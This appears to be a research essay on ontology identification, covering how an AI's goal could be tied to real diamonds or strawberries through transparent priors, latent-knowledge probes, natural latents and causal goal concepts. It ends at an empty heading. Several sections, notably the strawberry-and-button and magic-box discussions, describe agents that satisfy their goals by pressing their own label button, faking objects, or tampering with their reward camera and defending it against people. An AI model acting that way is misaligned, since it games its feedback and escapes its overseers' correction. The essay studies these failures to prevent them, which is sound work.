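Arbital suggests a "transparent prior" as a way to avoid searching for diamonds in AIXI's arbitrary programs. A prior is the set of hypotheses an agent starts with and their probabilities. It is transparent if every hypothesis is in a format where the utility function can look things up.

A fixed format doesn't necessarily limit what the agent can predict. Arbital's example is the dynamic Bayesian network, which describes the world as a set of variables at successive moments, with arrows from each variable to the ones it influences. Yudkowsky believed, though he had no citation, that such networks can represent any computer with limited memory. Because the arrows stand for causes, a program can start at the variable for a camera image and follow the arrows back to the light and the stone.

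A world model can be unreadable even if it is written in a readable format. In the network that best predicts the agent's sense data, the variables might be the memory cells of a simulated computer running some other program that models the world. We could see every arrow in that network, but only learn from it how one memory cell affects another.

Arbital expresses the hope that hypotheses could be written in a richer language of objects, causal relations and nested categories of similar things. The simplest accurate hypothesis in that language might already contain a category for diamond, say number 803,844. This is plausible if having the category makes the hypothesis shorter. If the category takes 1,000 bits to define and saves 20 bits for every stone it describes, it shortens the hypothesis once there are more than 50 stones to describe. An agent that has seen only a few diamonds may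 never form the category.

### Five categories, two matches

Suppose the agent's model contains five categories of solid, each with a record of its building blocks and how they join. The program searches for Arbital's tetrahedral pattern, in which each block contains six things of each of three kinds. It splits the pattern into four clauses and gives a category one point for each clause it fits. The program receives each category's number but not its name.

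| Category | Every block is six, six and six | Each block joins four others | It joins only blocks like itself | The joins form a tetrahedron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (graphite) | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 31 (silicon) | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 47 (silicon carbide) | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 58 (diamond) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 73 (lonsdaleite) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

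Diamond and lonsdaleite both match all four clauses of the pattern. A fifth clause about how the layers stack would distinguish them, but the programmers would have had to think of lonsdaleite when they wrote it.

The table describes typical blocks, but when the program counts individual atoms, the first clause also excludes some atoms in ordinary diamond. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon atoms are carbon-13, which doesn't fit the clause because it has an extra neutron. If an atom counts only when it and its four neighbours all fit, the share that counts in an ordinary diamond is $0.989^5\approx0.946$. An agent that maximizes the count would therefore pay up to about 6 per cent more for carbon with the carbon-13 removed, although no jeweller would.

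### Mixing the candidates or asking about them

The program now needs a rule for handling two matches. One option is to give each candidate a weight and maximize the weighted total. Suppose the agent can make either 100 tonnes of diamond or 120 tonnes of lonsdaleite. The two candidates have equal scores, so each gets a weight of one half. The diamond is then worth 50 and the lonsdaleite 60, so the agent makes only lonsdaleite.

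If the agent asks the programmers first and follows their answer, it expects $0.5\times100+0.5\times120=110$ tonnes of whichever material they name. In general, with weights $w_i$ for candidates $x_i$ and $M(x_i;a)$ for the amount of $x_i$ that plan $a$ produces, the value of asking is

$$V=\sum_i w_i\max_a M(x_i;a)-\max_a\sum_i w_i\,M(x_i;a)$$

Here $V$ is $110-60=50$ tonnes, far more than the agent loses by asking a question. $V$ is never negative, and it is zero when the same plan is best for every candidate. If both materials require the same furnace, the agent can build it while waiting for an answer.

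The formula treats the weights as probabilities that the programmers meant one material or the other. Equal scores do not justify this, since they show only that both materials fit the pattern. The programmers may have had no view about lonsdaleite, and when they hear of it they may decide that both materials count, or that the pattern needs another clause. A weighted mixture of the two candidates does not include the possibility that the pattern needs changing.

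Arbital suggests that the agent could also use a description to find the programmers it has to ask, as the agents that caused its code. That description also fits their managers, so it needs further clauses. The programmers could avoid the search by defining an answer as text from a particular keyboard. But then the agent would not count what they typed on a new keyboard as an answer, and it would count any text from the old one, whoever typed it.

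### Running the search again

Suppose the agent discovers quarks. If its new model still groups them into protons and neutrons, the pattern matches as before. If the new model drops those groups and lists the smallest particles directly, an ordinary carbon atom consists of 6 electrons, 18 up quarks and 18 down quarks. No block then contains six each of three kinds of particle, so nothing matches the pattern completely.

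A best-fit rule does badly here. Diamond and lonsdaleite each lose a point and fall to 3, the score silicon already had. The three candidates are now tied, and silicon is by far the easiest to make, so an agent that maximizes a weighted mixture of them would make silicon. It would be safer to require a complete match and to ask the programmers when nothing matches completely.

The agent could also keep its old model for comparison. If category 58 used to cover the stones in a jeweller's window, the new category that covers the same stones is a good candidate, whatever its particles are called. The programmers could check the candidates themselves if the model changed slowly enough, but they would have to repeat this after every major change.

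Arbital recommends starting with an agent that has a simple causal network to learn and a goal about something at least two causal steps away from its sense data. Researchers would then supply information that changes the network and see whether the agent's goal moves to the right place. For models with several levels of detail, Arbital suggests trying just two levels, perhaps with half adders, the circuits that add two binary digits. Engineers can build a half adder from different sets of logic gates, so researchers could test whether a program that finds half adders in one design also finds them in another.

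### Learning what the word refers to

In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the problem an artefact of the toy example. In the serious proposals he knew of, the agent starts with its perceptions, including what it hears people say, and works out both what the world is like and how words correspond to it, so nobody attaches nouns to parts of an ontology by hand. Its belief about what "diamond" refers to then changes with its theory of physics, and can help it choose between physical theories, since a theory in which diamonds don't burn must be wrong.

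Christiano's proposal can be written as ordinary Bayesian inference. Let $r$ be what the word refers to, $D$ the record of how people have used it, and $h$ a hypothesis about the world. The agent's belief about $r$ is

$$P(r=x\mid D,h)\ \propto\ P(D\mid r=x,h)\,P(r=x\mid h)$$

This avoids the trouble with quarks because $D$ concerns stones and speakers, and the agent can work out which particles make up the stones that people called diamonds. It also gives weights that are actual probabilities.

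However, usage does not settle every case. Suppose one in 10,000 stones of four-bonded carbon is lonsdaleite, and the agent has heard people call 20 stones "diamond", all of them ordinary diamond. The probability that all 20 would be ordinary diamond is 1 if the word covers only ordinary diamond, and $0.9999^{20}\approx0.998$ if it covers both materials. The agent has therefore learned almost nothing about whether lonsdaleite counts, and it still has to choose between mixing the candidates and asking.

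The term $P(D\mid r=x,h)$ also needs a source. It describes how people's use of a word depends on what the word refers to, for example that they mostly apply "diamond" to diamonds. This is a role definition too, in which diamond is whatever prompts people to say "diamond" in the right way. Learning replaces a pattern about atoms with a pattern about speech. This is an improvement because discoveries in physics rarely change how people use the word when they talk about jewellery.

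The best reply to Christiano is that an agent can know exactly what "diamond" refers to and have no interest in diamonds. Someone still has to connect the utility function to the referent, so that the agent maximizes the stones and not, for instance, the number of times people say the word. Christiano conceded that getting agents to care about things in the real world does seem to be a real problem, but he found ontology identification a strange way to describe or attack it. He added that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification that he had not seen in any public writing. He seems to have been right about patterns of protons, but his alternative doesn't explain how to connect the utility function to the referent.

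### Finding a concept by its shape

Language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, form internal concepts that nobody has labelled. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a six-person team in a training programme for alignment researchers, proposed finding a concept in such a network by its "shape". Researchers write down the relations the concept should satisfy, then search the network for a feature that satisfies them. A feature is a quantity that can be read off the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

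Hänni compared this with turning a theory into a Ramsey sentence and choosing the meanings that make the theory as true as possible. He objected that it is unclear which meanings are allowed, and that some convoluted meaning will probably fit very well. He suggested allowing only features that a network has learned because they were useful. This meets the requirement for natural candidates without a hand-made list or a measure of definition length. However, he admitted that nobody could yet list a network's features.

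Hänni's examples show that the relations in a description can also fit features other than the intended one. In a network that predicts a physical system, energy should be a quantity that stays constant over time but differs between systems. Momentum also fits that description, as do combinations of the two. To find a model's preferences, researchers could look for a feature that obeys the axioms of expected utility, but Hänni noted that the expected value of any quantity would obey them. His team had not yet run the new experiments he proposed.

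Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already done one search of this kind in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a model's representation of truth, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and adds each answer in turn to make a pair of texts. They run the model on both texts and record the activations. They then subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from those of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the search does not simply detect which answer the text ends with.

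They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. If $p^+$ is its output for the "yes" text and $p^-$ its output for the "no" text, the loss for that question is

$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\left[\min(p^+,p^-)\right]^2$$

Training minimizes the average loss. The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would also make it zero without indicating whether the statement is true, so the second term penalizes them. They give a loss of $0+0.25=0.25$, whereas 0.9 and 0.2 give $0.01+0.04=0.05$.

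The researchers trained the probe without using correct answers. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so they evaluated the probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten sets of questions, the probe answered 71.2 per cent correctly on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time after a correction for any bias towards one option, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. These averages exclude one of the six models because it had already trained on most of the questions.

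In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The results suggested that the model still represented the right answer when its output was wrong. Correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format may have caused the drop rather than the false answers. The researchers did not test a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

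### Features with the same shape as truth

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any way of labelling the questions 0 or 1, and write $h$ for the label of a given question. Let the probe output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. Then

$$L=\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2+\left[\min(h,1-h)\right]^2=0$$

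because the first bracket cancels and one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The loss is as low as it can be, whatever the labels mean. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most of their sets, and there are $2^{600}$ ways to label 600 questions. As in Newman's objection to Russell, almost anything can have the required structure. A second theorem shows that researchers can turn any probe into one that gives arbitrary labels without changing its loss, if they use a slightly corrected version of the loss.

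The theorems do not show that training will find a wrong probe. A simple probe can produce only some of the possible labellings, and training tends to find whatever stands out most in the activations. That could have been truth, so the researchers also ran experiments.

Researchers asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in a set of data separated the prompts by their last word instead. Contrast-consistent search did the same, with 100 per cent accuracy, from many of its 50 random starting points.

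A more realistic version added a character called Alice, who gave her opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. In a third experiment, Alice never stated her opinion of the text in question, but earlier examples explained that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the text was about a company, nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the answer Alice would have given. On other topics they were mostly right.

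The probe did not find what Farquhar and colleagues were looking for. It might have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs, but they did not claim that it had. It might just detect whether the word Alice uses to state her opinion matches the word in the answer.

Collin Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features resembling truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expected many such features. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth, so adding logical constraints would not rule them out. A search for diamond would face the same problem, because "what a jeweller takes to be diamond" and "what a swindler's customer takes to be diamond" have nearly the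 same relations to hardness, price and rings as diamond itself.

Diamond is an easier target in one respect than the answers to questions beyond human knowledge, because programmers can label plenty of stones but nobody has those answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained on correct answers worked well in all their experiments. Hänni's framework can include the stone labels by treating each one as another relation that the feature must satisfy.

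### When one model's variable must exist in another

These experiments leave open whether a new model will contain anything that corresponds to an old concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved conditions under which it must. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains these with latent variables, which are quantities in the agent's model that it does not observe directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

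Two conditions matter. The first is mediation, which means that the latent variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her variable is also redundant.

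To prove this, suppose Alice's variable is redundant, so that it always equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is a function of any mediating variable Bob might choose. Bob could choose $X_1$ or $X_2$, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's variable must be a function of each, which makes it redundant.

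Suppose a jeweller cuts a stone in two, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are complete measurements of the halves. Either half reveals whether the stone was diamond, so "diamond or not" is redundant. It does not mediate, because knowing that a stone is diamond does not explain why both halves of a blue diamond are blue. But the first part of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's variable, so any model that fully explains what the halves have in common must determine whether the stone was diamond, even if its physics is entirely new.

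The theorem also has an approximate version. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes each batch's median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians agree unless the coin is nearly fair. Knowing one batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

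As with the thermal probe, a small average error is not reassuring here. A variable that misclassifies one stone in 1,000 leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, but that figure holds only for the proportions in which stones now occur, and an agent that manufactures stones changes those proportions.

Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either observation alone and if the observations are independent once that quantity is known. When one exists, the theorem shows that a translation is possible but does not supply it. The agents still have to find which variable corresponds to each word, so a search program is necessary.

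### Could one program identify any concept?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a LessWrong post, argues that a single program able to find any human concept in any model, given some examples, would be implausibly powerful. The post responds to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report on how to extract information from a prediction model when the future it shows looks good but is actually bad.

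*Implications of automated ontology identification* considers yes-no questions, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. People can answer some easy cases perfectly. From those answers and the inner workings of a prediction model, a program must produce a "reporter" that answers further cases. To be safe, the reporter must never say yes when the true answer is no, though it may say no when the true answer is yes. To generalize, it must correctly say yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

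Every new "yes" from the program is certain to be correct, so the programmers can add that case to the easy set, train another prediction model and run the program again. If they can always find a suitable model, the process can stop only when the easy set contains every case, so a few easy examples would be enough to answer the question in all cases.

The post expresses doubt about this because extending a concept to strange cases often depends on what people value. Its example is a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy but starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. A program that extended "healthy" and "diamond" correctly would have to treat the two cases differently, and the post questions how it could have learned to do so from easy cases that involve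 no values. The post acknowledges that it has no formal proof that this is impossible.

Readers found several gaps. One pointed out that the process could keep improving forever without ever covering every case. For example, when judging whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, each round might add only essays with one more blank space at the end than the last. The authors agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round.

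Others objected to the demand for certainty. If each new label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 labels are all right is about 37 per cent, and for 10,000 labels it is about 1 in 22,000. So an identifier that is very reliable but not certain cannot safely treat its own answers as new examples. Several readers added that repetition cannot extract more information than the original examples contained. The authors replied that the examples might contain enough information, in which case the many rounds would be steps in one long calculation.

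Another reply is that the true concept may not have to decide every case. If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is still in the vault. The reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases. A planner meant to keep the diamond safe can choose a plan for which the answer is clearly yes.

The authors answered that an identifier would need to understand people's values to know where the clear cases end. The mirror-image dog supports this answer, since someone who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would have called it clearly healthy. But keeping to clear cases works better for diamond than for health, because a diamond maximizer can reject every doubtful stone and still make as many ordinary ones as its budget allows. It needs a boundary that lies safely inside the concept,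 and the programmers can draw one around the kinds of stone they have already examined.

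## Defining diamonds as the cause of certain observations

Arbital suggests that programmers who cannot describe diamond well enough could define it as whatever causes the pictures that they label "diamond". Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* explains that the definition should mention causes because an agent whose goal is a certain arrangement of pixels can achieve it by putting a photograph in front of its webcam. If the goal is instead a certain cause of those pixels, the agent has to act on actual stones.

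In symbols, let $y_i$ be 1 if the programmers labelled picture $i$ "diamond" and 0 if they did not. Let $V$ be a yes-or-no variable in the world model that lies upstream of the pixels, and let $V_i$ be its value behind picture $i$. The variable is a candidate for diamond if

$$V_i=y_i\quad\text{for every picture } i$$

Usually several variables pass this test.

### How far back to go

Suppose the programmers photograph 500 mined diamonds and 500 pieces of glass under the same lamp. All of the following helped to cause the pictures of diamonds:

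| Cause | Behind the "diamond" pictures | Behind the "not diamond" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of optics | all | all |
| The lamp | all | all |
| Great pressure deep underground | all | none |
| A stone that is diamond | all | none |
| Light with the pattern that diamond reflects | all | none |

The labels rule out the laws of optics and the lamp, because these also helped to cause the pictures of glass. They do not rule out the pressure, the stone or the light. The programmers can rule out the pressure by adding laboratory diamonds grown from gas at low pressure. They can try to rule out the light by photographing the stones from many angles and adding good imitations to the negative examples. But as long as no two pictures are identical, some rule about pixels, possibly a very long one, will reproduce all the labels.

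Philosophers who explain meaning by causes have the same difficulty, which they call the problem of distal content. When a toad snaps at a worm, a brain state represents what is in front of it. The worm reflects light, the light forms an image on the toad's retina, and the image produces the brain state. A causal theory has to explain why that state is about the worm and not the image.

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a representation is about whatever would cause it if the whole process were working properly. This helps explain mistakes, such as a toad snapping at a shadow in bad light. It doesn't settle which cause in the chain the representation is about, because the worm, the light and the image are all present when everything works properly.

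Fred Dretske thought that what an internal state represents depends partly on how many routes lead to it. If an animal can detect a poison by sight and by smell, the poison causes the state every time, while no single image or odour does. He recognised that "this image or that odour" would also fit every case, but replied that an animal that can keep learning new signs of the poison has no fixed list of them.

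Karen Neander argued that the toad's visual system responds to the image as a means of responding to the worm, not the other way round. Programmers likewise seem to photograph stones in order to tell the agent about stones, but this purpose does not appear in the pictures. To learn it, the agent would have to find the programmers in its world model and then study them.

### The strawberry and the button

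The labels themselves can favour the wrong cause, as Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, argued. In his example, programmers want an agent to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, a person called User1 puts various objects on the pedestal. User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each positive label therefore comes at the end of a chain:

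strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → it is on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges that it is a strawberry → User2 presses the button

Yudkowsky calls this a causal lattice, since other causes can join the chain at any point. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries, farms, or User2's beliefs explains that label. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, an agent has to take into account that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

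A concept from further down the causal chain also covers what happens further up, because strawberries are among the things that get the button pressed, but a concept from further up cannot cover later accidents. An agent that understands the whole lattice and looks only for the best predictor of the labels will therefore settle on "whatever gets the button pressed". It could then achieve its goal with a realistic plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

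How strongly the labels favour the button depends on how many of them are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are. To reproduce the labels from the concept "strawberry", the agent also needs a list of the exceptions, which takes

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{20}\approx138\text{ bits}$$

If it instead treats each label as having a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the cost is

$$1000\times\left[-0.02\log_2 0.02-0.98\log_2 0.98\right]\approx141\text{ bits}$$

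Suppose each extra bit in a concept's definition halves its prior probability. "Whatever gets the button pressed" fits the labels without exceptions, so it is more probable than "strawberry" if its definition is less than about 140 bits longer. If its definition is 100 bits longer, it is about two trillion times as probable as "strawberry", given the labels.

Other concepts lie in between. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors were plastic strawberries that fooled User2 and five were slips of her hand. "What User2 takes to be a strawberry" then has only five exceptions. The table gives the total number of bits for the extra definition length and the exceptions, assuming that this concept's definition is 60 bits longer than that of "strawberry" and that the definition involving the button is 120 bits longer.

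| Concept | Errors per 1,000 labels | Cost after 100 labels | Cost after 1,000 labels | Cost after 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 20 | 14 | 141 | 1,414 |
| What User2 takes to be a strawberry | 5 | 65 | 105 | 514 |
| Whatever gets the button pressed | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The concept with the lowest penalty is "strawberry" up to about 625 labels, then User2's judgement up to about 1,320, and the button after that. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse.

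Learning more about User2 has a similar effect, because an agent that already has a detailed model of her for other purposes can refer to her judgement in fewer bits. If the extra length falls from 60 bits to 10, her judgement overtakes "strawberry" after about 104 labels. Yudkowsky worried about an agent that understands only strawberries during development, passes every test, and learns psychology later.

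The calculation assumes that the agent must reproduce the labels from the goal concept alone. But whatever its goal is, an agent with a good world model has to explain why the button went down in front of a scarf. If the programmers tell it that the labels are User2's fallible reports about strawberries, it can attribute the error to the banana peel and keep "strawberry" as its goal. The errors then add the same number of bits under every goal concept, so they no longer favour the button as the goal. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a strong objection to ordinary learning from labels, but a weaker one to an agent that models its teachers. Someone still has to tell that agent what the reports are about. Otherwise, User2's reports fit both "strawberries" and "things that look like strawberries", and the agent has to choose between them.

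Experiments won't help the agent choose correctly. If it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, it gets a positive label, and it gets another if it makes a convincing plastic strawberry. Every result comes through the button, so every such test supports the hypothesis that the goal is to have the button pressed. Yudkowsky suggested that the agent could instead describe the doubtful case, in words or in detailed images from several angles, and ask whether that was what the programmers meant.

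A commenter on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* doubted that anyone could think clearly about these problems without at least a rough model of the AI system, including what counts as a goal or a concept in it. The reply defined a concept as anything that sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and a goal concept as one that marks the states an agent tries to bring about. The reply conceded that a separable goal is harder to find in a modern neural network. The bits in the table are also harder to determine for such a network, since nobody knows how to measure the length of a concept inside it.

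### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a related argument in 2022 about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which of its actions bring it reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

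Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The reward equals either the number on the box (the distal hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the proximal hypothesis). The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 written on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the distal hypothesis is false. After that result, the agent tries to control what the camera records, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

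In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through the six assumptions behind this conclusion and discussed cases where they might not hold.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can do well |
| It plans rationally when it is uncertain and recognizes when information is worth having | Agents with a different design, such as one that Cohen built to be pessimistic |
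| It does not start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more likely | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than any theory about the computer it runs on |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about their next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents with very few options |
| It would win a contest with less capable agents who tried to stop it | Agents that are not much more capable than their opponents |

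Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the agent's time horizon. Let $p$ be the probability of the proximal hypothesis, $g$ the extra reward per step that the agent could get by controlling the camera if that hypothesis is true, $T$ the number of steps it cares about and $c$ the cost of the test. Roughly, the agent should run the test if

$$p\,g\,T>c$$

With $p=0.01$, $g=0.5$ and $c=1$, an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead expects to gain 5 from the test, so it runs the test. An agent that plans five steps ahead expects to gain only 0.025, so it does not run the test.

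One objection is that a trained agent does not necessarily try to get reward. Training selects agents that behave in rewarded ways, just as a breeder selects dogs, and the dogs need not know about the breeding. Cohen replied that an agent that has to do well in a series of unfamiliar video games must treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that evidence. In the comments collected as *What is process-based RL?*, he described the issue as one of generalization, since an agent that knows its goal in a familiar setting has to work out what that goal means in a new one. He thought that being certain of a single answer would often limit its performance. This is a good reason to expect an advanced agent to consider the proximal hypothesis, but a weaker reason to expect it to find that hypothesis about as likely as the distal one, because their relative likelihood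 depends on how and where the agent was trained.

With the magic box, the reward keeps arriving through the camera, so the test with the paper produces new evidence. If the programmers instead define diamonds with 1,000 labelled pictures before they switch the agent on, and never add another, covering the camera produces no label. The test therefore cannot count against the stone, and the agent has no reason to run it. However, both hypotheses still fit the 1,000 pictures, so the agent's prior probabilities decide between them.

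An interviewer asked whether the programmers could put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signal that those numbers did not count. Cohen answered that the proximal hypothesis would then become "what the camera sees, unless the programmers have given the signal", which is only slightly longer. He thought that enough exceptions might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he wanted someone to find out. The exceptions would have to be irregular for this to work, because a single short clause can cover any number of regular ones.

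### Looking for a common cause

Donald Davidson used triangulation to explain how thoughts come to be about things in the world. When a child learns the word "table", the child's response is caused by the table and by many events in between, including some at the child's nerve endings. Davidson held that a second person settles which of these causes the word refers to. One line runs towards the table from the child and another from the teacher, and the word refers to the cause where the lines meet.

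Programmers could give an agent several kinds of instrument to help identify the diamond as the cause of its observations. A camera, a balance and a thermal probe share no wiring, and the nearest thing that affects all three is the diamond. But everything that caused the diamond to be there also affects all three, so looking for a common cause only excludes causes that are too close to the instruments.

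A statistical test can exclude many of the causes that lie too far back in the causal chain. Suppose half the stones that formed under great pressure are diamond and half are garnet, and that the probe and the balance each accept 98 per cent of diamonds and 2 per cent of garnets, with independent errors. Both instruments then accept $0.98^2\approx96$ per cent of diamonds, as expected if their results are independent once we know the stone is diamond. Among all the stones that formed under pressure, each instrument accepts half. If their results were independent there too, both would accept a quarter of the stones, but they both accept about 48 per cent. Most of the agreement therefore remains unexplained until we know which kind of stone it is, which explains all of it. The mediation condition in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is this requirement that the results be independent once the cause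 is known.

The test fails if an earlier cause perfectly determines which stone is on the tray. If User1 never makes a mistake, "User1 decided to put a diamond here" explains the agreement as well as "this is a diamond" does. The programmers can fix this by having her sometimes choose stones blindfolded.

Using several people as labellers helps less than using different instruments, since a plastic strawberry that fools one person by sight will probably fool another. Having one of them taste it would be better. Even then, the labels must not all pass through a single button, or the agent can treat the button as the thing they have in common. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides datasets for studying such arrangements, in which each case has several imperfect yes-or-no measurements and one true answer. Triangulation also assumes that nobody is interfering with the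 instruments, because if the agent alters all the readings at once, the agent is their common cause.

### Restricting what the agent may learn

Yudkowsky listed several ways to stop the concept from moving downstream, including a limit on complexity. Once the agent has learned "strawberry" well enough, the programmers forbid any longer concept. With the figures above, a limit of 50 extra bits would exclude both User2's judgement and the button. But those figures can change when the agent revises its world model. If the agent already represents the button, "the button is down" may be a much shorter concept than "strawberry", and the limit would then favour the button.

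The programmers could also bar any path through the labeller, so that the agent must relate the object on the pedestal directly to the label, without mentioning User2 or the button. To enforce this, they would have to find User2 and the button in the world model. Yudkowsky's main worry was that the agent would find the nearest concept that the rule doesn't block. For example, it might learn that a strawberry is an object that reflects light of certain wavelengths and has dots at a certain spacing. That description doesn't refer to User2, but if she looks for exactly those features, it fits every fake that would fool her.

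He thought engineers might still manage it. A learning algorithm might notice when its concept of an object starts to contain information that belongs in its model of a person. It might strongly tend to store everything about User2 in one place, or its model might be too coarse for a description of fruit to include a theory of her psychology. Each of these requires a world model with clear boundaries between objects and people.

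Conservatism instead has the agent achieve its goal in ways as similar as possible to the positive examples. If User1 always bought the strawberries at one supermarket, the agent buys the same brand at the same supermarket. Which link in the causal chain the agent has learned then matters less, because the agent keeps every link as it was in training. This works well for an agent that has to deliver one strawberry, but it severely restricts a diamond maximizer, because an agent that saw only mined diamonds would have to keep mining even if it could grow them more efficiently. The programmers also have to specify which similarities matter, or the agent may reproduce irrelevant details of the examples, such as a banana peel on the floor.

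To test such remedies, Yudkowsky proposed a toy environment in which a simulated User2 makes regular mistakes and the agent can press the labelling button itself. New ways to manipulate the button would appear only after training. A successful algorithm would learn the compact properties of the strawberry and keep pursuing them. Arbital gives a simpler version, in which an agent that could fool its own sensors or make fake objects must still pursue the real thing.

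### Counting the things that people can handle

*Half-baked idea*, a LessWrong post from 2025, proposes a way to pick the right link without labels. An agent watches a room full of animals through a camera, and the programmers want it to care about the animals, not their images. They list properties of the images, such as continuous motion and certain sizes and relative speeds. The agent looks for the world model that contains the most objects with those properties. If the camera shows 10 animals and the building holds 50, a model of the screen contains 10 such objects and a model of the building contains at least 50, so the agent chooses the building.

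The post acknowledges that this requires a limit on complexity, because otherwise the agent could add any number of objects to its model. It also suggests measuring the density of objects that matter in a situation instead of their total number.

The post argues that the method should find the right objects because people mostly care about things they can affect through ordinary activities such as walking and carrying. It illustrates this with a video game in which everything is made of small balls, including the boxes that the player has to push into place. Whenever the player moves, some of the balls swap places at random. The player can easily push a box but cannot control an individual ball or a particle of light, so the agent should conclude that the goal concerns boxes. The same reasoning would pick out the stone in a causal chain that runs from ancient pressure to reflected light,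 since the stone is the part people can pick up, cut and sell.

Ease of handling is a promising way to choose between links of very different sizes and speeds. But it doesn't exclude a plastic strawberry or a button, which are both easier to handle than most things. The programmers would need further properties to exclude those, which brings back the problem of writing a description that only the right thing fits.

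One commenter objected that the method leaves too much work to whoever writes the list of properties, and that the agent might also find those properties in atoms, quantum fields or individual cells. The commenter also doubted that the agent could match people's intentions very closely without communicating with them. The author replied that the method is meant only to distinguish real strawberries from pictures of them, which should be easy in a model built from things people can handle, and not to teach an agent human values. On speed, a commenter pointed out that people sometimes want to move things at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that everything moves with the Earth. The author answered that the properties should refer to relative speeds, and that they serve only to identify what people care about, without limiting what anyone may do with it.

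### Christiano's hack

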